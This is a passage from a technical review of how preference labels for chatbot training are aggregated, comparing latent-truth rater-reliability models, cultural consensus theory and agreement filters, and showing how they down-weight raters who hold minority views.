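Both formulas have two solutions that fit equally well. Reversing every reward and every rater's reliability leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which raters are right and which are reversing their labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, resolve this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. Their method, designed for training agents in control tasks, starts by trusting all raters equally, so the larger group determines the direction in which rewards begin to grow. In simulations with a reliable majority, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time. If two groups of raters hold opposing values, though, the method classifies the smaller group as adversarial.

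### Language-model preferences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently applied these models to chatbot training. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each preference label is correct and sets each rater's reliability to the average probability across that rater's labels. The method also uses the trained language model's own estimate of which answer is better, so it does not need several raters per pair. During training, a label with a 70% chance of being correct counts 70% towards the answer the rater chose and 30% towards the other.

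Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's model directly. Each rater's error table has three outcomes: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. They infer a true preference for each pair, discard the ties, and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. They tested this on MultiPref, which has 227 identified raters, and on HelpSteer2, using three methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. Across two base models, their approach improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant.

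The reliability estimates appear to contribute most of the gain. With one base model and training method on MultiPref, the full approach raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the extra weight for agreement, the win rate was 45.4%, and without the reliability estimates it was 42.5%.

But estimating reliability also changed which pairs the model trained on. The share of pairs dropped as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Dropping the pairs on which raters themselves were least confident raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, about half the full gain. Huang and colleagues did not test whether dropping the most evenly split pairs, without estimating anyone's reliability, would work as well.

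The HelpSteer2 results are another reason to doubt that the gains come from judging individual raters. The dataset has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in a pair's list of labels as if it were one rater. This gave them six raters for a project that employed about 1,000 people, so each one almost certainly combines many people's work. The six had different scoring patterns and training improved, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the method captures useful differences in reliability. The improvement could equally come from removing ambiguous pairs.

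The reliability scores from these models can also be misleading. The model used by Huang and colleagues has no term for difficulty, so it can lower the scores of raters who get many ambiguous pairs, although they say it does not penalize these raters unfairly. If the model assigns equal probability to *A* and *B* on half of a rater's pairs, the rater gets half credit for each of those pairs, whichever answer they gave. A rater who is right on 90% of the clear pairs would then score 70%. In MultiPref, most of the very low scores belonged to people who had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a cutoff would mainly remove newcomers and occasional workers.

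### When raters hold different views

Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary of differing judgments rather than an objectively correct answer. The calculation is the same under either description, and it gives less weight to people who hold a minority view.

In the ten-rater example, the inferred labels nearly always match the majority view, as they would under a simple vote. Measured against those labels, a majority rater is 90% accurate. A minority rater is 90% accurate on uncontested pairs and 10% accurate on contested ones, or 66% overall. A minority rater therefore gets a log-odds weight of 0.66, compared with 2.20 for a majority rater. The two minority raters have 7% of the total weight, although they cast 20% of the votes.

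The lower weight also applies to pairs that nobody contests. Suppose the project uses these weights on a new, uncontested pair, and two minority raters choose *A* while one majority rater chooses *B*. All three are equally careful, so *A* has a 90% chance of being the answer that everyone's view supports. The model gives *A* only a 30% chance because it gives the majority rater more weight than the other two combined. Even on a question of simple fact, it would take four minority raters to outvote one majority rater.

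On a contested pair where each rater follows their own view, the model gives odds of more than ten million to one in favor of the majority's answer, while the soft label would be 80%. The odds are this high because the model treats the eight matching labels as independent evidence about a hidden fact, when they may reflect one shared opinion.

The next table extends the example to larger shares of contested pairs. MACE competence assumes that raters choose *A* and *B* equally often when spamming.

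| Rater | Accuracy against the majority view | Log-odds weight | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| Minority rater, 30% of pairs contested | 66% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Minority rater, 50% contested | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Minority rater, 70% contested | 34% | −0.66 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 0 | 0 |

When 30% of pairs are contested, MACE estimates that a minority rater is spamming on 68% of all pairs. When half are contested, neither MACE's spamming estimate nor the log-odds weight can distinguish this rater from someone choosing at random. When more than half are contested, the log-odds weight turns negative and the model treats the rater's choices as evidence for the opposite answers, even on pairs where everyone agrees, whereas an agreement filter would only remove the rater's votes.

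GLAD's difficulty term does not solve this problem. Because easiness is always positive, a rater with positive ability has a better than even chance of being right on every item. GLAD therefore cannot represent someone who sides with the majority on uncontested pairs and against it on contested ones. Treating the contested pairs as hard reduces the penalty, but the model still assumes that they have one right answer.

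*RE-PO* would also treat identical labels differently depending on the rater. Suppose two raters choose *A* on a contested pair, and the language model currently gives *A* a 20% chance of being the better answer. If one rater's reliability is 90%, Bayes' rule gives a 69% chance that their label is correct. If the other rater's reliability is 66% because they hold the minority view on other pairs, the chance is 33%.

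*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) found that, in simulations with raters split 80/20 between two groups, Dawid and Skene's model and MACE recovered the majority's labels well but recovered fewer of the minority's as the share of contested items grew. A model with several answer keys can avoid this because it does not have to treat one group's answers as correct for everyone.

### When one true label is a reasonable assumption

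Assuming one true label is sound when the answer does not depend on who is asked. Examples include whether a patient has a condition and whether a smile involves the muscle around the eyes. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes Dawid and Skene's model as a noisy measurement model that applies equally to diagnostic tests. Some preference items are of this kind, such as a pair in which only one answer solves an equation. A company that wants raters to apply a written policy can also treat the label the policy requires as the true one, provided the policy is clear about which label applies.

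Even then, raters need to do better than chance overall and make their mistakes independently. If most of them miss the same subtle error in a proof, the model will infer that the flawed proof is correct and give less weight to any rater who noticed it. A few reliable gold questions can reveal this, as the five gold pairs did for CrowdBT.

A project can check part of the assumption with its own data. If the model is right, two raters' disagreements with the inferred labels should be unrelated. In the ten-rater example, each minority rater disagrees with those labels on 34% of pairs, so two of them would both disagree on about 12% by chance. They both disagree on 25%, nearly always because they share a view that the model cannot represent. Random mistakes at the same rate would not produce this excess, but a shared misunderstanding of the instructions would, so someone still has to read the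 pairs on which these raters differ from the rest.

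## Cultural consensus theory

Latent-truth models produce an answer key even when raters hold two different sets of views. Cultural consensus theory uses much of the same mathematics but also checks whether the group shares one set of answers. Anthropologists developed it to solve a problem with interviews, described in *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986). An interviewer who asks people about local plants or illnesses usually knows neither the right answers nor which people know the most.

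The question was topical because Derek Freeman had recently disputed Margaret Mead's account of Samoa, and anthropologists were arguing about how ethnographers know what they claim to know. Romney and colleagues built on work by J. S. Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them what kind of manioc each plant was. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster repeated the test. Boster concluded that agreement indicates knowledge.

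### Estimating competence without an answer key

The theory makes three assumptions:

1. **Common truth.** Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone interviewed. "Correct" means correct according to the shared culture.
2. **Local independence.** People answer independently, so their answers are related only through the answer key.
3. **Homogeneous items.** Each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

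A person's competence, *D*, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a true/false question guesses and is right half the time, so a person with competence *D* answers correctly with probability *D* + (1 − *D*)/2. A person who is right 90% of the time therefore has a competence of 0.80.

Two people both know the answer with probability *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>*, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. If *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of questions on which they match, then

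$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2M_{ij}-1 = D_iD_j$$

The left side of the second equation is agreement corrected for guessing, which researchers can calculate without an answer key. Three people give three such equations with three unknowns. Writing *m* for corrected agreement, the first person's competence is

$$D_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true/false general-knowledge questions. For three of the students, the pairwise agreements, corrected for guessing, were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, which give competences of 0.35, 0.99 and 0.71. Their actual scores, also corrected for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. With more than three people there are more equations than unknowns, and factor analysis finds the competences whose pairwise products come closest to the observed agreements. Across all 41 students, the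 estimated competences correlated 0.93 with competences calculated from the correct answers.

The last step infers the answers by a weighted vote, in which each person's weight is ln((1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*)), the same log-odds weight as in the simplified version of Dawid and Skene's model. The vote got 39 of the 40 questions right. It got the wrong answer on whether an actor named Burton played Spartacus, because most students wrongly believed he did.

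The method needs few people when their competence is high. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling any true/false question correctly with 99% confidence.

### Checking for a single culture

If everyone shares one answer key, the corrected agreement between any two people is the product of their competences, plus sampling noise. The table of corrected agreements then contains a single pattern. Each eigenvalue of the table measures how much of the agreement one pattern accounts for, so the first should be much larger than the second. Everyone's competence should also be positive. Romney and colleagues ask for a first factor "several times" as large as the next. Later researchers usually require a ratio of at least three to one, as in *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a study of food preferences.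 *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (2016) instead proposes testing how much better the estimated answers and competences predict people's responses than guessing does.

The check can show that there is no consensus to estimate. In Guatemala, Weller had asked people to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicine. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and average competence was 0.82. For hot and cold medicine, the shares were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative competence values. Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 12 people whose values were positive, in case they shared a separate culture, but still found no single factor. They concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicine. A latent-truth model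 would instead have returned an answer for each disease and a list of apparently unreliable people.

Answers can pass the check even when the beliefs people share are false. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, asked 234 yes/no questions about bleeding after childbirth. The answers of 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants passed easily, with a first eigenvalue more than five times the second. Over three-quarters of each group named malevolent spirits as a cause of life-threatening bleeding, and only about a third thought that a retained placenta could cause forceful bleeding. Among 14 professionally trained attendants, none blamed spirits for life-threatening bleeding and 93% named a retained placenta.

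Sibley and colleagues left the trained attendants out of the consensus model and compared them with the others separately. If they had pooled everyone, the check would probably still have passed, because the trained group was small and differed significantly from the lay women on only 20 questions. The model would then have estimated lower competence for the people with medical training.

### The ten-rater example

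With balanced labels, corrected agreement equals kappa, so in the ten-rater example it is 0.64 between raters with the same view and 0.256 between raters with different views. The table also needs each rater's agreement with themselves. If raters labeled everything twice, they would repeat 82% of their choices, so this value is also 0.64.

The first two eigenvalues of this table are about 5.4 and 1.0, and the rest are zero. The ratio is above five to one and all ten competences are positive, so the data pass the usual check for a single culture. All ten raters are equally careful and have a true competence of 0.80. The majority raters' estimated competence is also 0.80, but the two minority raters get only 0.40.

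Few projects have raters label everything twice. Romney and colleagues treat each rater's self-agreement as unknown and fit only the agreement between different people. That lowers the minority raters' competence to 0.36 and raises the ratio to about ten to one, so the data pass the check even more easily.

The next table shows how large a minority has to be before the check detects it, with 30% of pairs contested and self-agreement known.

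| Minority raters | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio | Majority competence | Minority competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 5.38 | 1.02 | 5.3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 of 10 | 4.94 | 1.46 | 3.4 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 4 of 10 | 4.61 | 1.79 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 of 10 | 4.48 | 1.92 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The check fails only when at least four of the ten raters hold the other view. With two minority raters and half the pairs contested, the ratio is still four to one. The minority raters' values turn negative, making the problem visible, only when more than half the pairs are contested.

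The second factor contains the information that the competence score leaves out. Majority raters have values of about −0.09 on it and minority raters about 0.69, while someone clicking at random would be near zero on both factors. The square root of the sum of a rater's two squared values is 0.80 for all ten raters, but would be 0.60 for a majority rater who followed their own view only 80% of the time. The two factors together therefore separate how careful raters are from which view they hold. In *Cultural Consensus and Cultural Consonance*, Dressler (2020) discusses a related use of residual agreement, the agreement left over after accounting for the consensus, to describe diversity within a culture.

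A second factor does not show why some raters agree with each other, and it takes at least two raters to produce one. If only one of ten raters held the other view and nobody labeled any pair twice, a single factor would fit the data perfectly and give that rater a competence of 0.32. A majority rater who followed their own view on only 66% of pairs would get the same score. Having both raters label some pairs twice would distinguish them, because the dissenter would make the same choice both times on 82% of those pairs and the careless rater on 55%.

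### Several answer keys

Anders and Batchelder extended the theory in 2012 to groups with more than one answer key. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, give the general rule for how far two people's answers correlate:

$$\rho_{ij} = \rho(i,\text{key}_i)\;\rho(j,\text{key}_j)\;\rho(\text{key}_i,\text{key}_j)$$

The first two terms measure how closely each person follows their own group's key, and the third measures how similar the keys are. In the ten-rater example, the two keys have a correlation of 0.4, so the corrected agreement between the groups is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256. The one-key model has no third term, so fitting it to this low agreement lowers the minority raters' estimated competence.

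To fit the model, researchers choose a number of keys, and the software assigns each person to one of them while estimating the keys. They then generate artificial data from the fitted model and compare its eigenvalues with those of the real data. Anders and colleagues advise using the smallest number of keys that reproduces the real eigenvalue pattern. In a simulation with three groups of 20 people answering 30 questions, the model put everyone in the right group. It also recovered groups as small as six people with 30 questions. But Anders and colleagues warn that an extra group may not show up as a factor if it is small compared with the largest group or its key is very similar to the main one. Many minorities among preference raters could meet one or both conditions.

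In this model, each person has only one answer key, but a rater might share one group's views on politics and another's on how long an answer should be. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, in *When there is more than one answer key*, treat how much individuals draw on different cultural models as a separate question, since people learn from both personal experience and schooling. Anders, Alario and Batchelder, in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, present CCTpack, a free program for fitting models with several keys.

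### Scores, comparisons and embeddings of new ideas

Other versions of the theory handle different kinds of answer. In the model for continuous scores, a person forms a private estimate *Y*, which is the consensus value plus an error, and reports

$$X = aY + b$$

The error depends on the person's competence and the item's difficulty. A small *a* keeps a person's scores close together, and *b* shifts them all up or down. Such a model could attribute the milder verdicts of the multilingual raters in HelpSteer3-Preference to how they use the scale, whereas an ordinary agreement score would count them as disagreement.

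Anders and Batchelder also published a version for ordered categories, such as a five-point scale. Another model, for yes/no answers, allows the consensus on an item to be a value between 0 and 1 rather than a firm yes or no. *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) adds "don't know" answers, and *The Interval Consensus Model* combines answers given as ranges.

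*Hierarchical Paired Comparison Modeling, A Cultural Consensus Theory Approach* presents the version of the theory closest to preference annotation. It estimates a consensus value for each alternative from people's choices between two at a time, much as Bradley-Terry estimates rewards. Its strong-consensus model assumes that everyone follows the same values with varying accuracy. Its weak-consensus model lets individuals' values deviate slightly from the consensus and also estimates each person's self-consistency, which is lower if they prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. This comes close to separating carelessness from dissent, but it only allows for minor deviations and needs people to compare alternatives from one fixed set. Preference datasets usually have new answers for every prompt, so such cycles can seldom appear.

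The classic models also estimate a separate consensus value for each item, so they cannot predict the consensus on an item nobody has answered, as reward models must. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) adds machine learning to the theory to model groups whose members hold incompatible consensuses. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) applies a model with several consensuses to public opinion on responsible AI.

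### Language models in place of informants

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies the theory to answers written by language models. Pothugunta and Lalor describe the theory's use in machine learning as still limited. They asked ten models how people in ten countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey, using six versions of each prompt. They then compared the resulting 60 sets of answers per country with those of human respondents.

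The models agreed with each other less than people did on happiness and well-being in the less ethnically diverse countries, but more than people did on corruption and on science and technology. The models' consensus matched the human one on at least 80% of the questions about corruption, but on less than half of those about science and technology. A developer who replaced raters with models could therefore get high agreement on answers that few people in the country would give.

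Two features of the method weaken these comparisons. Six answers from the same model are not independent, which violates the theory's second assumption and probably inflates agreement among the models. The competence formula also ignores the sign of a person's value on the first factor, so someone who consistently answered against the consensus could score as high as someone who consistently followed it. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that higher competence means closer agreement with the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge.

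*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies the eigenvalue check to panels of four personas, all played by one language model, that judged 310 moral dilemmas for each of 20 countries. Every panel passed, with median ratios of about 22 and 23 for the two models tested. The personas chose the same side about 95% of the time, and one would expect a high ratio from four near-copies of a single respondent. The paper therefore also reports that the panels were not unanimous on about 9% of dilemmas for one model and 11% for the other.

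### What carries over to preference pairs

The derivation works for any choice between two options, and the check would be useful before a project starts scoring raters. Romney and colleagues suggest that the model's assumptions probably fail when the average correlation between people is much below 0.3. For a balanced two-way choice, that average is close to kappa. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, at about 0.26, are near the threshold, while the InstructGPT labels, at about 0.46, are above it. The ten-rater example is also above it, at 0.50, so a dataset can exceed the threshold and still misrepresent a fifth of its raters.

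The method also needs raters to judge many of the same items. All 41 students answered the same 40 questions. In MultiPref, any two raters would share only about two response pairs if the pairs were assigned at random. Even with 20 shared pairs, a corrected agreement of 0.256 has a standard error of about 0.22, which is too large to reliably distinguish that agreement from one of 0.64. A project could solve this by giving all its raters the same few hundred pairs, at extra cost.

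The assumption of homogeneous items is harder to satisfy. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that estimates hold up well when questions differ in difficulty. But differences in difficulty cannot represent a minority rater who goes against the majority view on contested pairs, a limitation GLAD shares. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is very sensitive to people who "know" incorrect answers. They considered this acceptable because they were studying shared knowledge, and wrote that "preference" data would need other kinds of models.

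In cultural consensus theory, a rater's competence has a clear meaning only when the question has an answer the rater could know. For example, Korean speakers share conventions for replying politely to an elderly stranger, and a rater can know those conventions well or badly. If raters are asked which of two polite replies they like better, there is no shared answer to know, and a low competence score measures only how unusual a rater's taste is. Many preference tasks ask which answer is "better" without saying whether raters should judge by shared conventions or by their own taste. Raters could be asked separately what they prefer and what most people in their community would prefer. Answers to the second question are the kind of data the theory was designed for, and competence could be scored from them without counting the rater's own preferences.

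## What agreement filters remove

In the ten-rater example, all the scoring methods described so far rank the two minority raters below equally careful colleagues. To check whether this happens to real raters, researchers need a dataset in which someone has identified the spammers by other means and kept their labels. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable ones. For most of the others, nobody had recorded who the spammers were, or the spammers' labels were no longer available.

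### Filters tested on known spammers

In DICES-350, 123 people in the United States judged whether a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations were safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, flagged 19 of these raters for low-quality work. The other dataset consists of answers to 16 opinion questions from a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, which Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) report in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. It has 207 respondents, including 40 flagged as spammers. In both datasets, everyone answered every item.

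Fleisig and colleagues gave each rater three scores: a competence estimate from MACE, a worker quality score from CrowdTruth, and the average Cohen's kappa with every other rater. For each score, they removed more and more of the lowest-ranked raters and checked how well the filter separated spammers from genuine raters and how the remaining labels changed. They also removed raters at random for comparison.

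A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES raters correctly, because 104 of the 123 are genuine. Removing a flagged spammer raises that figure, and removing a genuine rater lowers it by the same amount, so a filter beats this baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat the baseline when they removed less than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2–4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline. On the survey, no method beat the baseline at any cutoff, so at least half of the people removed were always genuine.

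As MACE, kappa and CrowdTruth removed more raters, the answers to each item generally became less varied, especially with CrowdTruth. This alone doesn't prove that the filters removed dissenters, because removing people who click at random would have the same effect. A better test is to compare the average label for each item after filtering with the average among all the genuine raters. On the survey, the gap between the two changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, and then grew. On DICES, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. Averages over fewer people are noisier, which explains some of the growth, but not why it was faster with CrowdTruth, since the other methods removed just as many people.

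Fleisig and colleagues conclude that these filters work best when they remove fewer than 5% of raters. On DICES, that is at most six people, so at least 13 of the 19 flagged raters would stay. A project that filters this cautiously will keep most dissenters, but also most spam unless it has another way to find it.

These results depend on who counts as a spammer. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues found that most flagged spammers looked much like genuine raters, and that the few who stood out tended to give fixed answers. For DICES, the tendency to give fixed answers is partly a result of the flagging criteria, which included giving fixed answers. Some of the unflagged raters may also have been careless, in which case the filters removed fewer genuine dissenters than the figures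 suggest.

### Why a fixed answer can score well

Suppose that 70% of raters label each conversation safe and 30% label it unsafe. Someone who answers "safe" every time without reading will match 70% of the other raters. A genuine rater who answers "safe" on 70% of the conversations and "unsafe" on the rest, independently of the others, will match them only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In general, if a share *s* of raters gives the common answer, the advantage of always giving it is

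$$s - \big(s^2 + (1-s)^2\big) = (2s-1)(1-s)$$

This is positive whenever *s* is between one half and one. The spammer benefits because genuine raters sometimes dissent. On items where "unsafe" is the common answer, the spammer loses points, so the strategy works best when the same answer is common throughout the dataset.

Preference pairs are usually better protected against raters who choose without reading. If the interface shuffles the two answers, a rater who always picks the first one will agree with the others only about half the time. But if most raters prefer the longer answer on a typical pair, a rater who always picks the longer one will agree with them more than half the time.

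Fleisig and colleagues also tested the filters on simulated spammers. All three methods worked well on spammers who answered at random. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed to find them in either dataset. MACE found all of them in DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer. A spammer who gave that answer every time nearly always matched what MACE inferred to be the truth, and so looked highly competent.

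Kappa's failure is surprising because a rater who never varies their answer has a kappa of zero with anyone who does, since their raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. Fleisig and colleagues point to the high agreement that raters get by giving a common answer, but this explains the CrowdTruth result better than the kappa result. The simulation may be part of the reason. Kappa is undefined for two raters who both give the same answer throughout, and software that counts such a pair as perfect agreement would raise the simulated spammers' averages. On the real spammers in DICES, kappa did about as well as MACE.

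### CrowdTruth's worker score

CrowdTruth removed the most variation, although its designers wanted to preserve disagreement. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, argue that majority voting and similar methods create artificial data that hides real ambiguity. Their score for rater *i* multiplies agreement with each of the other raters by agreement with the others' pooled answers:

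$$Q_i = \frac{\sum_{j,k} \cos(v_{ik},\,v_{jk})\,Q_j\,U_k}{\sum_{j,k} Q_j\,U_k}\;\times\;\frac{\sum_k \cos(v_{ik},\,V_k-v_{ik})\,U_k}{\sum_k U_k}$$

Here *v<sub>ik</sub>* is a list of ones and zeros showing which options rater *i* chose on item *k*, and *V<sub>k</sub>* is the sum of these lists over all raters. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, so for a choice between *A* and *B*, it is 1 if two raters chose the same option and 0 if they didn't. *U<sub>k</sub>* is the item's clarity, which is high when raters agree on the item. The full version also gives more weight to options that raters use consistently. All the scores start at 1, and the program recalculates them until they settle.

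A rater who dissents scores lower on both factors of the product, so the penalty compounds. In the first round of the ten-rater example, a majority rater scores about 0.69 and a minority rater about 0.47, which is 32% lower. With mean pairwise agreement, the minority rater's score is 16% lower. Later rounds give contested items less weight, which narrows the gap somewhat.

This adjustment doesn't help a lone dissenter. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item that 19 workers label one way and one worker labels another. Because the item looks clear, CrowdTruth penalizes the dissenter heavily, even if they are the only expert or the only member of a small cultural group.

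A rater who gives the same answer every time also does well on this score. In the example with a 70/30 split on every conversation, a rater who always answers "safe" gets a first-round score of about 0.64, compared with about 0.44 for a typical genuine rater.

Agreement tests can exclude a language model, like a human rater, for siding with a minority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human raters. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of people, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. The paper recommends variants of the test for researchers who want a model to represent each group. The test also gets easier to pass as people disagree more, and a model that answered at random started to pass once agreement among people fell below 0.1.

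### Removing raters and outvoting them

A filter that removes raters discards all their labels, including those on items where all raters agree. A majority vote keeps every rater but discards the losing labels on each item. The effect of removing a rater depends on whether a vote follows. The table shows how often the minority's answer becomes the recorded label on a contested pair in the ten-rater example, with ties counted as half.

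| How the project records a label | All ten raters | Without the two minority raters |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rater per pair | 26% | 10% |
| Majority of three randomly chosen raters | 15% | 3% |
| Majority of all raters | 2% | Under 1% |

Removing raters who disagree with the consensus does the most damage when a project collects one label per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. If ten raters all vote on every pair, majority voting discards nearly all of the minority's answers even when no rater is removed.

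*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on data annotation, argues that high agreement scores require removing divergent raters or labels. This is true of some projects but too strong as a general claim. For example, clearer guidelines probably account for part of the rise in agreement on HelpSteer2.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied what majority voting hides in DICES-350. They fitted simple rules to the labels of each rater and each demographic group. For example, a rule might label a conversation unsafe if the user presents a false claim as true and the model kindly changes the subject. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters considered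 the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The researchers then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority labels. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn that these groups objected. The rules explained fewer disagreements for women, white raters, Gen Z and college graduates. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their views were closer to the majority label.

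This is evidence about voting rather than filtering by agreement, because Oesterling and colleagues used the labels of all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged. Their rules can only make a conversation count as unsafe, so the method can find a group that wants more caution than the majority, but not one that thinks the majority is too cautious.

### A second acceptable answer

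Choosing one winner can also discard an answer that most raters accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The answer 1957 refers to Malaya's independence, and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater could reasonably accept both answers but cannot say so when required to choose one.

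The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge model-written answers to 107 prompts, with three answers per prompt. Three participants judged each prompt's answers and could accept any number of them, including none. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two participants. Choosing a single winner would discard at least one of these answers. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer that discussed the language's role in national identity.

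The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers, almost the same as the observed figure. The figure is therefore evidence that participants were willing to accept most of the answers, but not that those who accepted the same second answer shared a view. The participants' written justifications are better evidence, because Chua and colleagues found coherent practical, local and cultural reasons in the examples they inspected.

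The study does show how choosing one winner can distort how much support each answer appears to have. Answer *A* won on 57 prompts, *B* on 36 and *C* on 14, although participants had accepted *B* most often overall (220 times, against 212 for *A* and 193 for *C*). On 44 prompts, at least two answers tied for first place, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decided the winner. Any project with three raters per item will have many such ties if its raters may accept several answers.

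Chua and colleagues did not remove raters or train a model. An acceptable answer may also be worse than the winner, and a company that needs one answer could reasonably choose the better one. The loss is greater when a reward model learns that the second answer is bad, because the model then treats a discarded answer that most people accept like one that most people reject.

### How much demographics explain

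If agreement filters remove dissenters, they may remove more people from some demographic groups than from others. How many more depends on how closely people's labels follow their demographics, and in most studies the link is fairly weak. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analyzed tweets, each labeled as sexist or not by six people. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance, and the tweets' content mattered far more. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured associations between people's characteristics and their labels for election-related posts on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest was 0.27, between political ideology and labeling a post as speculation. Other significant associations, such as those with education and area of residence, were mostly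 between 0.07 and 0.17.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language. They used a statistical model that shrinks weak effects towards zero and allows for some raters being stricter than others. In two of the datasets, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Ratings often depended on the combination of rater and text. In one dataset, for example, older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words.

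Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, find instead that gender and race consistently help to explain polarized labels in four datasets. The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Maurer and colleagues' main effects show whether a group gives higher ratings on average. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos check, for each comment, whether people within a group are less divided than a random group of the same size. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, the two groups can have the same average rating and still disagree about both comments. An agreement score compares labels item by item, so it would penalize the smaller group in this case.

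Some polarization did not match any group of raters. In the two datasets with about five raters per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos checked every possible group of three or more raters and found comments on which all the groups were polarized. They estimate that up to 20 raters per comment are needed to attribute polarization reliably, but most preference projects use five or fewer.

Inaccurate demographic records may also hide some of the link. The Mechanical Turk workers surveyed by Huang, Fleisig and Klein said they frequently lied on demographic questions. False answers put people in the wrong groups, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

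These findings count against the idea that an agreement filter mainly removes members of particular demographic groups, but they do not show that the people it removes are careless. A rater can hold a consistent minority view unrelated to age, gender or ethnicity. In one dataset studied by Maurer and colleagues, raters' attitudes to a particular comment, such as whether it should be removed, predicted their labels more consistently than demographics did.

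Sampling is another reason for caution. Maurer and colleagues split more than 4,000 raters in one dataset into two random halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. In another dataset, Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to slang and misspellings only because they happened to receive more of the texts that contained them. Some demographic groups in DICES-350 have only about two dozen members, so the rules that distinguish them may not hold for a new sample.

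### When dissent is a mistake

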